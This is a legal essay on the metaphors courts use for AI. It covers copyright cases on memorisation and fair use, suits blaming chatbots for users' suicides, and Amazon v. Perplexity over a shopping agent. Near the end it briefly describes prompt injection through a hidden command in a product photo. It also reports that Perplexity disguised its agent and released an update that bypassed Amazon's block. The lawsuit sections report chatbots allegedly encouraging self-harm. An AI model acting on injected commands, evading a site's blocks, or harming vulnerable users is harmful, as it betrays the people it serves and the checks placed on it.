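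Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 freely downloadable models for memorized text from 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. A model that gives every correct token a 90% chance will produce the whole 50-token passage about once in 200 attempts. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the test on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold.

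Most models had memorised little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but the share varied greatly between books. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It shows the share of each book's 50-token passages that a model could reproduce with at least the stated probability per attempt.

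| Model | Harry Potter, 1% chance | Harry Potter, 50% chance | *Sandman Slim*, 1% chance | *Sandman Slim*, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Extracting a book in pieces is impractical because the user must already have half of the text. But Llama 3.1 70B wrote a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages starting from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D", the beginning of the novel's first line. The researchers only had to supply a new heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

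The copying machine comparison fits this model's memory of Harry Potter but not of *Sandman Slim*. Developers have some control over how much a model memorises, and removing duplicate texts before training reduces it. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, whereas two Chinese models of similar size had memorised 4% and 6%.

In 2026 another team reported a much higher figure. It trained commercial models further on one author's novels, gave them plot summaries of other books, and reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. In London Freelance's *Once more, with feeling*, a branch of the British journalists' union presented such results as proof that AI "does make copies". Cooper accepts that some of the extracted passages, hundreds of words long, are genuine. But the 85–90% figure counted any run of five matching words, collected from about a hundred times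 as much generated text as the book contains, and the summaries often repeated the book's own phrases. He published his objections because people preparing lawsuits had asked him about citing the study.

### Students, collages and blurry pictures

The field's vocabulary favours the student metaphor. Wolters Kluwer's *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases* points out that people describe AI in human terms, as networks that learn, know and memorise. OpenAI has likened training to the broad education that prepares people to solve new problems. This comparison emphasises the spread of knowledge and implies that firms need no licence. "Memorise" also likens the model to a student, but it hurts the firms' case, since a student who recites a whole novel has copied it. Lemley and Cooper regret the word because it sounds like a metaphor, as if a model memorised a text the way a person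 does when studying for an exam. They write that researchers use it only as a technical term.

Three illustrators chose a different comparison in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed in January 2023, when they described the image generator Stable Diffusion as a "21st-century collage tool". Someone who pastes other people's pictures into a collage has used those pictures, so the comparison prioritizes artists' control of their work and implies that existing copyright law already covers the software. But it poorly describes how the software works. GenLaw's *Metaphors* concedes that an output can look like a collage, but objects that no author selects and arranges the pieces.

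Judge William Orrick at first dismissed the claim that the model was an infringing work, and asked the artists to explain what they meant by compressed copies. He let an amended version proceed in 2024, after the artists had quoted a boast by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file. Stability's own metaphor helped its opponents, as Prodigy's comparison of itself to a newspaper had in 1995.

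The best-known literary comparison also relies on compression. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), an essay in The New Yorker, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang likened the chatbot to an image format that saves space by discarding detail. In his account, the software keeps the gist of the web and fills the gaps with plausible guesses, which would explain its false statements. Chiang argued that people mistake this for learning because the chatbot paraphrases. A student who puts the textbook in other words seems to have understood it better than one who recites it, but the chatbot has to use other words because it has lost the exact wording.

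Chiang was writing about whether chatbots are useful, but lawyers can apply his comparison to copyright, since a blurry copy of a photograph is still a copy. How well the comparison fits again depends on the book, because Llama can reproduce much of Harry Potter but almost nothing recognizable from *Sandman Slim*.

### Two judges and the schoolchildren

American courts decide these cases under fair use, a part of copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. The first factor favours a transformative use, meaning one that serves a new purpose. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California applied these factors to the training of language models on books, two days apart.

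In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". The authors objected that Claude would help produce masses of rival books. Alsup replied that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would cause "an explosion of competing works". He reasoned that copyright exists to encourage new works and does not protect authors against competition.

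Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models retained compressed copies of the books. But the authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave users infringing text, so he did not have to consider how the comparison to a student applies to a model that reproduces text it has memorized.

The student comparison also counted against Anthropic, because students have to buy or borrow their books. Alsup held that scanning books Anthropic had bought was fair use but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

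In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative and ruled for the company. But he thought Alsup had brushed aside the fourth factor, market harm, which he called "undoubtedly the single most important" (quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025). Teaching children to write, Chhabria wrote, is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing books in a tiny fraction of the usual time. He worried less about famous novelists than about unknown ones, who might never get noticed among so many cheap books. He expected training without permission to be illegal in many cases. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued presented no real evidence that Llama was flooding the market for their books.

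Chhabria was equally dismissive of the copying machine metaphor. At an earlier hearing, according to *The rare bug is an existential threat*, he considered the argument that the model was itself a version of the books. He said this would mean putting Llama next to the comedian Sarah Silverman's book and finding them similar, an idea that "makes my head explode". He also relied on an expert who could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words of the plaintiffs' books.

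That finding can be true even though the extraction study found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff. Cooper and colleagues asked for only about 37 words at a time, and prompted the model with up to 800 tokens of the real text to get them. Nobody would read a book that way, so the result is weak evidence of lost sales.

The judges therefore agreed on the first factor and disagreed on the fourth. Alsup did not count competition from new books that copy nothing, but Chhabria did, because he thought it could destroy the incentive to write that copyright is meant to protect. Alsup's comparison emphasizes learning and progress, while Chhabria's objection to it emphasizes authors' livelihoods.

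Chhabria is right that no school turns out novels by the million. But if a thousand people read the plaintiffs' thrillers and then wrote their own, no court would treat the competition as a copyright injury, so he needs a reason to treat competition from a machine differently. One reason is that those readers copied nothing and need no defence, while Meta copied whole books and had to show that the copying was fair. The student comparison hides this difference because it describes what the model does with a text and leaves out the company's copying.

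An older case involved the fourth factor but no dispute about schoolchildren. Ross Intelligence copied the case summaries in Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival research tool. A federal judge in Delaware held in February 2025 that this was not fair use, mainly because Ross was developing a substitute for Westlaw. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026. The Rio Times reports that the court distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI, which leaves the disagreement between Alsup and Chhabria unresolved.

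### Whether the trained model is itself a copy

European courts have looked more closely at what remains in a model after training. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs. OpenAI answered that its models learn statistical relationships and do not store text (San Miguel, *GEMA v OpenAI*). On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled for GEMA. It held that the memorised lyrics in the model were themselves a reproduction, and that producing them in response to simple prompts was a further one (Osborne Clarke, *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, 2025).

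EU copyright law helped GEMA because it covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", which includes a table of numbers. OpenAI relied on an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts to find patterns and other information. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the judgment as allowing training under that exception unless it leads to memorisation. On that reading, a model may learn from copyrighted work as a student does, but its developer is liable if the model reproduces the work from memory.

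One week earlier, the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, had dropped its claim about training, which took place outside the UK. It argued instead that the model, Stable Diffusion, was itself an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge disagreed because the model did not store Getty's photographs.

Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* predicts that an international consensus will take years. The rulings conflict less than they appear to. GEMA could show that the model reproduced songs almost word for word, while Getty's case rested only on the nature of the model itself, under a British provision on infringing copies. Neither judgment would settle a case in London about Harry Potter or one in Munich about *Sandman Slim*.

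A later German ruling, against the music generator Suno, set a looser test. According to Conventus Law, the court did not require an exact copy, since audio models discard detail by design. Suno argued that its model was too small to hold its training data, and the court answered that GEMA had claimed only six works. Firms in American cases make the same mistake of arguing from averages when they cite low overall extraction rates, although a few books are in the model almost whole.

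MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* describes the objection that "the file inside the machine" is a misleading metaphor, because a model holds the results of a statistical process and not a stable copy. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) adds that extraction depends largely on the user when the prompt is long and specific. That is a good answer when a lawyer needs thousands of attempts to extract a text, but a weak one when a few words produce a whole novel. Lemley and Cooper, who focus on American law, expect judges to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if people can easily get the work out. Lemley has represented defendants in several of these cases, including Anthropic and Meta, though by that test Meta's model would contain a copy of Harry Potter.

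If a model counts as an infringing copy of the works it has memorised, a court could order it destroyed, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs, and award up to $150,000 per work in the United States. If Llama 3.1 70B is a copy of Harry Potter, every download of the model also distributed the novel. Cooper and colleagues note that treating models as copies would be harsher on models that anyone can download than on models that companies keep on their own servers, without a good policy reason. Applying the copying comparison strictly thus leads them to suggest that legislators may want to pass a statute protecting developers, except those who knowingly made training choices that increased memorisation.

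### Dolphins at Lake Balaton

The first generative AI case at the EU's highest court, *Like Company v. Google*, began with a 2023 article on a Hungarian website, which reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarize the article. The website's owner sued under a right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their articles, and a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, complained that the referral confused a chatbot with a language model and a search engine.

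At the hearing in March 2026, the participants argued through analogies. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General, who advises the judges, compared Google's conduct to reproducing a book without permission in one country and distributing it in another. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, objected that it is closer to reading a copy in one country and then reciting or summarising it in another. He normally dislikes equating human and machine learning, and used this analogy only because he thought Szpunar's was worse. The choice of analogy has legal consequences, because Szpunar's treats training and answering as parts of one act, which a court could judge together, while Guadamuz's treats them as two acts under two countries' laws.

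Szpunar relied on neither comparison in the solution he proposed on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He added that EU law generally permits training under the exception for text and data mining. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) sets out the two tests he proposed for a chatbot's answers. A chatbot's use of an article can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot got round a paywall or another technical barrier, or if the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts in an article.

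The second test resembles Chhabria's concern with the market but is much narrower, since it protects publishers only from substitutes that borrow their expression. Oddly, inventing details helps Google under this test, although it hurt the company in the Munich libel dispute. Gemini's summary described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep and said critics were worried about the animals, but none of these details was in the article. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the example therefore probably fails Szpunar's test.

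Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, did side with publishers on two points. He rejected Google's argument that putting an article online without a paywall implies permission to reuse it, and he would hold a chatbot's provider responsible when infringement is inherent in its business model or when it takes no effective steps against it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, doubts that this is enough, because the opinion assumes that publishers can bargain with Google, and no competition authority has found that they can. The opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule. Szpunar also warns that intellectual property law can deal with only a small fraction of AI's consequences.

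### Reading, theft and new legislation

AI firms in the United States, where fair use might already protect them, have used the student comparison to resist new limits. OpenAI urged the White House in March 2025 to preserve American models' "ability to learn from copyrighted material". President Trump made the same argument that July. He said that a person who reads a book gains knowledge without breaking copyright law, and that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article.

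The US Copyright Office had rejected the comparison in a report that May. It reasoned that fair use does not excuse every copy made for learning, and that a student could not copy a whole library to get an education. The Office did not ask for a new statute, preferring to let the market for licences develop. But Senator Josh Hawley opened a hearing in July 2025 by calling the training "the largest intellectual property theft in American history", and then proposed a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal that would let people sue firms that train on their work without consent.

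In the UK, by contrast, the same comparison supports new legislation. British law has no general fair use defence, and its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. Campaigners for text mining used the slogan "the right to read is the right to mine", but Parliament would have to create that right for commercial AI developers. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception that would cover them, with a way for copyright owners to opt out.

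Musicians and writers, among them Elton John, called the plan theft. The word implies that the law already forbids the conduct, so they mainly asked for help enforcing it. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, proposed requiring AI firms to disclose which works they had used. The Lords backed her repeatedly in 2025, but the House of Commons refused, and the resulting Data (Use and Access) Act only required ministers to report on the issue.

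"Theft" describes training no more exactly than "reading" does, because the owner still has the book. Murray, in *AI Pirated my Art and Birthed Infringing Works*, blames such metaphors for confusing the legal analysis. Philipp Hacker argues in Verfassungsblog's *Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (2025) that training also differs from reading, because it needs at least a temporary copy and captures the economic value of the work. He still thinks the EU's copyright exception covers training, so he wants legislators to make AI firms pay authors through a royalty or a levy. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a study funded by Meta, replies that copyright still applies to what a model produces, and doubts that stronger rights over training are worth the lost growth. With a levy, courts would not have to decide whether each model had studied a work or copied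 it, but somebody would still have to decide which authors receive the money.

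## Product, speaker or companion: chatbots accused of causing harm

Families have sued chatbot companies over harm they say the chatbots' replies caused to users. The companies compare those replies to books and video games, which the First Amendment protects, while the families compare the chatbot to a dangerous consumer product. State lawmakers have also compared chatbots to friends and therapists.

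### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with software that plays a character, and Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. By his mother's account, he fell in love with one of them, withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. In February 2024 he killed himself after exchanging a few last messages with that character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing power.

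Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Courthouse News, it cited failed suits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference". It also compared its characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in 2011 when it struck down a ban on selling violent games to children. Treating chatbots like video games gives priority to the public's freedom to read and play, and leaves little room for lawsuits or new statutes over chatbots' replies.

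In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused on 21 May 2025 to dismiss most of the claims. Her order accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but the company first had to show that the output was speech. Conway thought it had relied on analogies without developing them. She wrote that the question was how Character.AI resembled protected media, not whether it did. The Supreme Court had explained that games resemble books by communicating ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. Character Technologies had not given a comparable explanation for words that a language model strings together, so in Sunstein's terms it had listed the shared characteristics without supplying the principle.

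Conway also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett reasoned that a company makes an expressive choice when it writes an algorithm to remove certain posts, but that perhaps no human makes that choice when the company leaves the judgement to a language model. Conway found Character.AI closer to the second situation and was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech "at this stage".

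The company had also argued that product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, could not apply because its app was a service. American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when a pedestrian claimed that its design had distracted the driver who hit him. Conway therefore separated Garcia's complaints about content from those about design. The content complaints concerned the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. The design complaints concerned the lack of age checks and tools for reporting problems, the characters' human mannerisms and the inability to block indecent material. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

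People on several sides have overstated this ruling. Courthouse News reported Conway as saying that language models are not speech, but she only declined to rule that they are. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers described the core issue as whether the language model itself was a defective product, which goes further than Conway's point about the app's design. Conway was also assuming that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges must at that stage.

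No higher court reviewed the order. In July 2025 Conway refused to permit an immediate appeal (Rinkerman, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, 2026). In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants settled several similar suits at the same time.

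### Where design stops and expression starts

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman rejects both parts of the ruling. He thinks that words strung together are plainly speech, and that the only open question is who the speaker is. He also thinks the line between an app's defects and its ideas isn't real, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does.

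His objection is strong for the characters' human mannerisms, such as typing "Uhm" to seem nervous or showing moving dots as if someone were composing a reply. Conway counted these as design, yet novelists write hesitations too. The objection is much weaker for age checks, which the company could add without changing the dialogue. Goldman answered that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites, so his answer no longer holds for every kind of site.

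Goldman also suggests that the company spoke only of its users' rights because claiming to be the publisher of its characters' words would have weakened its position in any future libel suit.

### Raine and the suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, aged 16, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and killed himself the following April. His parents sued OpenAI. Their first four claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* are for defective design and missing warnings, each brought under both strict liability, which applies even if the maker was careful, and negligence, which requires proof that the maker was careless.

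In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, blamed his misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It also invoked Section 230. Misuse is a product-law defence that works best against uses a maker could not foresee, and it is easy to foresee a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot. The Section 230 defence has the same weakness as in *Bouck*, because the disputed words were ChatGPT's own.

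AI companies do not always invoke Section 230 in their defence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* cites *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme. OpenAI won under ordinary libel law without raising Section 230. The institute interprets this as caution, because a ruling that AI output isn't speech could deprive companies of protection under both the statute and the First Amendment.

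On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California joined *Raine* with 11 other suits, over the Raines' opposition, and paused, until a new judge took over, arguments about whether the claims were legally sound (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The lawyers who requested the order had used the heading "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but neither title settles whether ChatGPT is a product. Their petition keeps the case on the design side of Conway's line by describing ChatGPT's dangers almost entirely as features: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like empathy, flattery, and availability at any hour.

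Courts had still not settled in 2026 whether a chatbot is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. In *K.G.M.*, a California case about social media, the judge ruled that the platforms were not products and kept the product liability claims from the jury. Other California courts have disagreed, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. But the plaintiffs in *K.G.M.* won on negligence. A family suing a chatbot company may therefore still win by proving negligence, even if the court decides that the chatbot is not a product.

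State governments have relied more on allegations of deception. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also object to its collection of children's data and argue that the chatbot's flattery and imitated emotion build dependence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

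A deception claim avoids much of the dispute over categories. When a company tells parents that its app is safe, the company itself is speaking, and the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. The states still have to prove that the assurances were false, but they can do that without establishing whether a chatbot's replies are speech or a product.

### One reply in three categories

The table sets out, in simplified form, what an injured user must prove in an American court under each comparison.

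| Comparison | What the user must prove | Whether the company's care matters |
|---|---|---|
| Product, strict liability | The chatbot is a product, its design or missing warnings made it unreasonably dangerous, and the defect caused the injury | No |
| Product or service, negligence | The company owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the injury | Yes |
| Speech | The reply belongs to a kind of speech that the First Amendment does not protect, such as threats or incitement, and an ordinary claim also succeeds | Only if the reply is unprotected |
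| Professional service | A professional relationship existed, the advice fell below a competent practitioner's standard, and it caused the injury | Yes, judged by the profession's standard |

Imagine a 15-year-old who has talked for weeks to a chatbot that plays an older friend. He writes that his antidepressants make him feel flat. The chatbot replies that he sounds more like himself without them and that his parents don't need to know. He stops taking them and ends up in hospital.

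If the chatbot is a product, his parents will focus more on its design than on the sentence. They will argue that the company tuned the character to keep him talking, gave parents no warning and never checked his age. They will need to show that a safer design was feasible, perhaps one that refers users with questions about medication to a doctor, and that it would probably have kept him out of hospital. The case can then proceed to the exchange of evidence, where the parents may see the company's internal safety tests.

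If the reply is speech, the judge has to decide whether the First Amendment protects it. The reply was not a threat or incitement. Incitement means urging people to commit a crime at once, and it is not a crime to stop taking a medicine. A magazine could print the same bad advice without being liable to its readers. The judge would probably dismiss the case, so the parents would never see the tests.

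The reply is hard to defend if it counts as a professional service, since any psychiatrist could testify that patients should not stop such drugs abruptly and unsupervised. But the parents must first show that the boy was something like a patient, which will be harder because the company will answer that the character was a friend. Conway noticed a similar weakness in Garcia's case. Sewell had talked to a character described as a licensed therapist, but his mother had not specifically alleged that he believed the character was licensed.

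The comparison to a doctor fits some other cases better. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, and so in effect practised medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A personal dosing schedule is much more like a prescription than a chat about feeling flat is.

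Comparing chatbots to professionals could also help people harmed by a chatbot's users. A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Since the 1976 California decision *Tarasoff*, many states have required or allowed therapists to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person. A court that compared ChatGPT to a therapist could draw on these rules to find a similar duty, though it would have to decide what counts as a threat among hundreds of millions of conversations.

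### Defenders of speech and their critics

Civil liberties groups support the speech comparison even when they do not defend the chatbots' replies. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argues in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without constitutional protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology gave the example of a government ordering chatbots to recognise only two genders. The law scholar Eugene Volokh added that great literature manipulates emotions too. *Romeo and Juliet* romanticises teenage suicide, and he does not want a jury deciding whether that was reasonable.

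Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, replies that a chatbot's output is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and does not communicate anyone's thoughts. This does not answer Branum's point, which is about what readers may learn and holds even if the text has no author. The law professor Mary Anne Franks has a better reply. She says that calling something speech does not make it protected, and that some states already make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves.

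Volokh's comparison also overlooks that a chatbot answers one person, who may have just said that he wants to die, while *Romeo and Juliet* has the same words for everyone in the theatre. A private conversation is a closer comparison than a play, but it helps the families less than they might hope, because American law also leaves people largely free to give their friends terrible advice.

### Product, companion and therapist in statute

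Legislators can decide how to classify AI systems without waiting for judges. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide and let injured users sue developers. The bill would settle the argument over whether software is a product or a service, and would put users' safety ahead of developers' freedom to experiment. Developers could still argue that a chatbot's output is protected speech, because Congress cannot remove First Amendment protection by classifying speech as a product.

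The European Union has already classed software as a product in its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person need not prove that the maker was careless, and can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely, which makes it easier to sue over an opaque model. But the preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. European judges may therefore face the same problem as Conway. The 15-year-old's parents could argue that the chatbot malfunctioned, and the company could reply that their complaint was about information.

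No body of law governs friends, so lawmakers who think of chatbots as companions have to write the duties themselves. Garcia called the app's characters companions in her testimony to the US Senate, where she also objected to a memory that builds up "a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia (2025)). California wrote such duties into law in October 2025 with SB 243. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, and excludes ordinary customer service bots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also limit sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

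SB 243 puts children's welfare first, and its rules follow from comparing chatbots to companions. Books and household appliances don't need notices that they aren't human, and nobody worries that they will replace a child's friends. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human may do little for a child who already knows that the character is software and loves it anyway. The law also gives an operator that doesn't know a user's age fewer duties than one that asks.

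Illinois regulated chatbots as therapists. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the governor signed in August 2025, bans therapy offered through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or treat clients on its own. The state can fine violators up to $10,000. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law, and the American Psychological Association had warned federal regulators earlier that year about chatbots posing as therapists. Both groups stress competence, but they also represent people whose work chatbots might replace. That interest doesn't make their concern wrong, because patients can complain about a licensed therapist and regulators can suspend the therapist's licence.

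Illinois's law is clear for an app that advertises therapy but less clear for a general chatbot that people confide in, which is the kind families mostly complain about. Zane Shamblin also died by suicide, and his parents accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to act as an unlicensed confidant and therapist. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, they also say it displayed a message about handing him over to a human but then continued the conversation. If Illinois enforces its law only against companies that use the word "therapist", others can avoid it by calling their chatbot a friend.

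### Does the law make a chatbot's output into speech?

Margot Kaminski and Meg Leta Jones argue in *Constructing AI Speech* (2024) that each area of law constructs the technology for its own purposes, so asking how chatbots disrupt the law is the wrong place to start. First Amendment law deals with speech and speakers, so judges applying it see chatbot output as possible speech and are puzzled that no human meant it. Consumer protection law deals with businesses and customers, and risk regulation deals with hazardous systems, so neither has difficulty with a machine that lacks intentions. On this account, AI output becomes speech only when lawyers bring it under an area of law concerned with speech, and choosing that area is a political decision.

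Conway's order supports them. She also allowed Garcia's claim under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices to proceed. The characters' statements that they were real people raised a puzzle under the First Amendment, but they were ordinary evidence for this claim.

The account underrates two things, however. First, American lawyers cannot choose freely among these constructions, because the Constitution overrides statutes. If a court decides that companion chatbots produce protected speech, it can strike down parts of SB 243. Second, some interests in speech do not depend on how lawyers construct them. A ban on chatbots discussing divorce would keep people from learning about divorce, whether it appeared in a media law or a product safety code.

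Judges could therefore leave open how to classify a chatbot's output and consider what a particular rule prevents people from saying or reading. An age check or a break reminder prevents very little, but a rule against chatbots telling children to stop taking prescribed medicine does restrict content. A legislature could defend that rule by pointing to the child's age and the specific danger, and would need to do so whether its statute called the chatbot a product, a friend or a therapist.

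## Browser, assistant or intruder: AI agents that act for a user

A chatbot does harm through words, but an AI agent can also place an order or open an account, and a court then has to decide whose act it was. American judges have examined this question most closely in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute about shopping.

### How the agent shops

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which works much like Google Chrome but includes an optional agent, the Assistant. A shopper who has logged in to Amazon can tell it to buy the cheapest 12-pack of toilet paper. According to the appeals court, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Comet then requests the pages from the shopper's own computer, and Perplexity's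 servers never contact Amazon's.

Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products could not use the store. Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Comet sent Chrome's string instead. When Amazon blocked the agent anyway, Perplexity released an update that bypassed the block, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

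### A burglar, an employee and Safari

Amazon made two comparisons that put the owner's control first. In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), it likened the agent to an intruder, saying that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* reports a gentler comparison with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part.

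Amazon also said it was protecting its customers. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post, explains the most serious danger, prompt injection. A language model does not reliably separate its user's instructions from the material it reads, so a dishonest seller could hide a command in a product photo and steer the agent to a different purchase. Amazon's other complaint, that the agent spoils the shopping experience, is weaker. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet did not let customers add items to an existing delivery. But a shopper who sends an agent has chosen to skip the usual experience, which includes the sponsored products that Amazon is paid to display.

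Perplexity's blog accused Amazon of not believing in "your right to hire labor", meaning an assistant or employee who acts for you, as Customer Experience Dive reported. In court, its lawyers instead compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Both comparisons put the shopper's choice first, but a shop can turn away a customer's employee, whereas few people think a customer's browser needs the website's approval. Wu makes the same distinction in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, between an extension of the user and a separate visitor, like a friend sent to the shop. Amazon's lawyers pointed out that Perplexity had itself described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Prodigy's own advertising had hurt its defence in the same way.

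Comet's disguise as Chrome looks worse if Comet is seen as an intruder than if it is seen as a browser. Educated Guesswork notes that the browsers Brave and Vivaldi also often send Chrome's string, because many websites mishandle software they do not recognise. That explains why a new browser might do the same, but it is a weaker excuse for Comet's maker, which Amazon had expressly asked to identify its agent.

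### Access and authorization

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. It punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and lets victims sue. The Supreme Court explained in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that to access a computer means to enter it. Authorization is permission to do so. The statute's wording thus treats cyberspace as a place.

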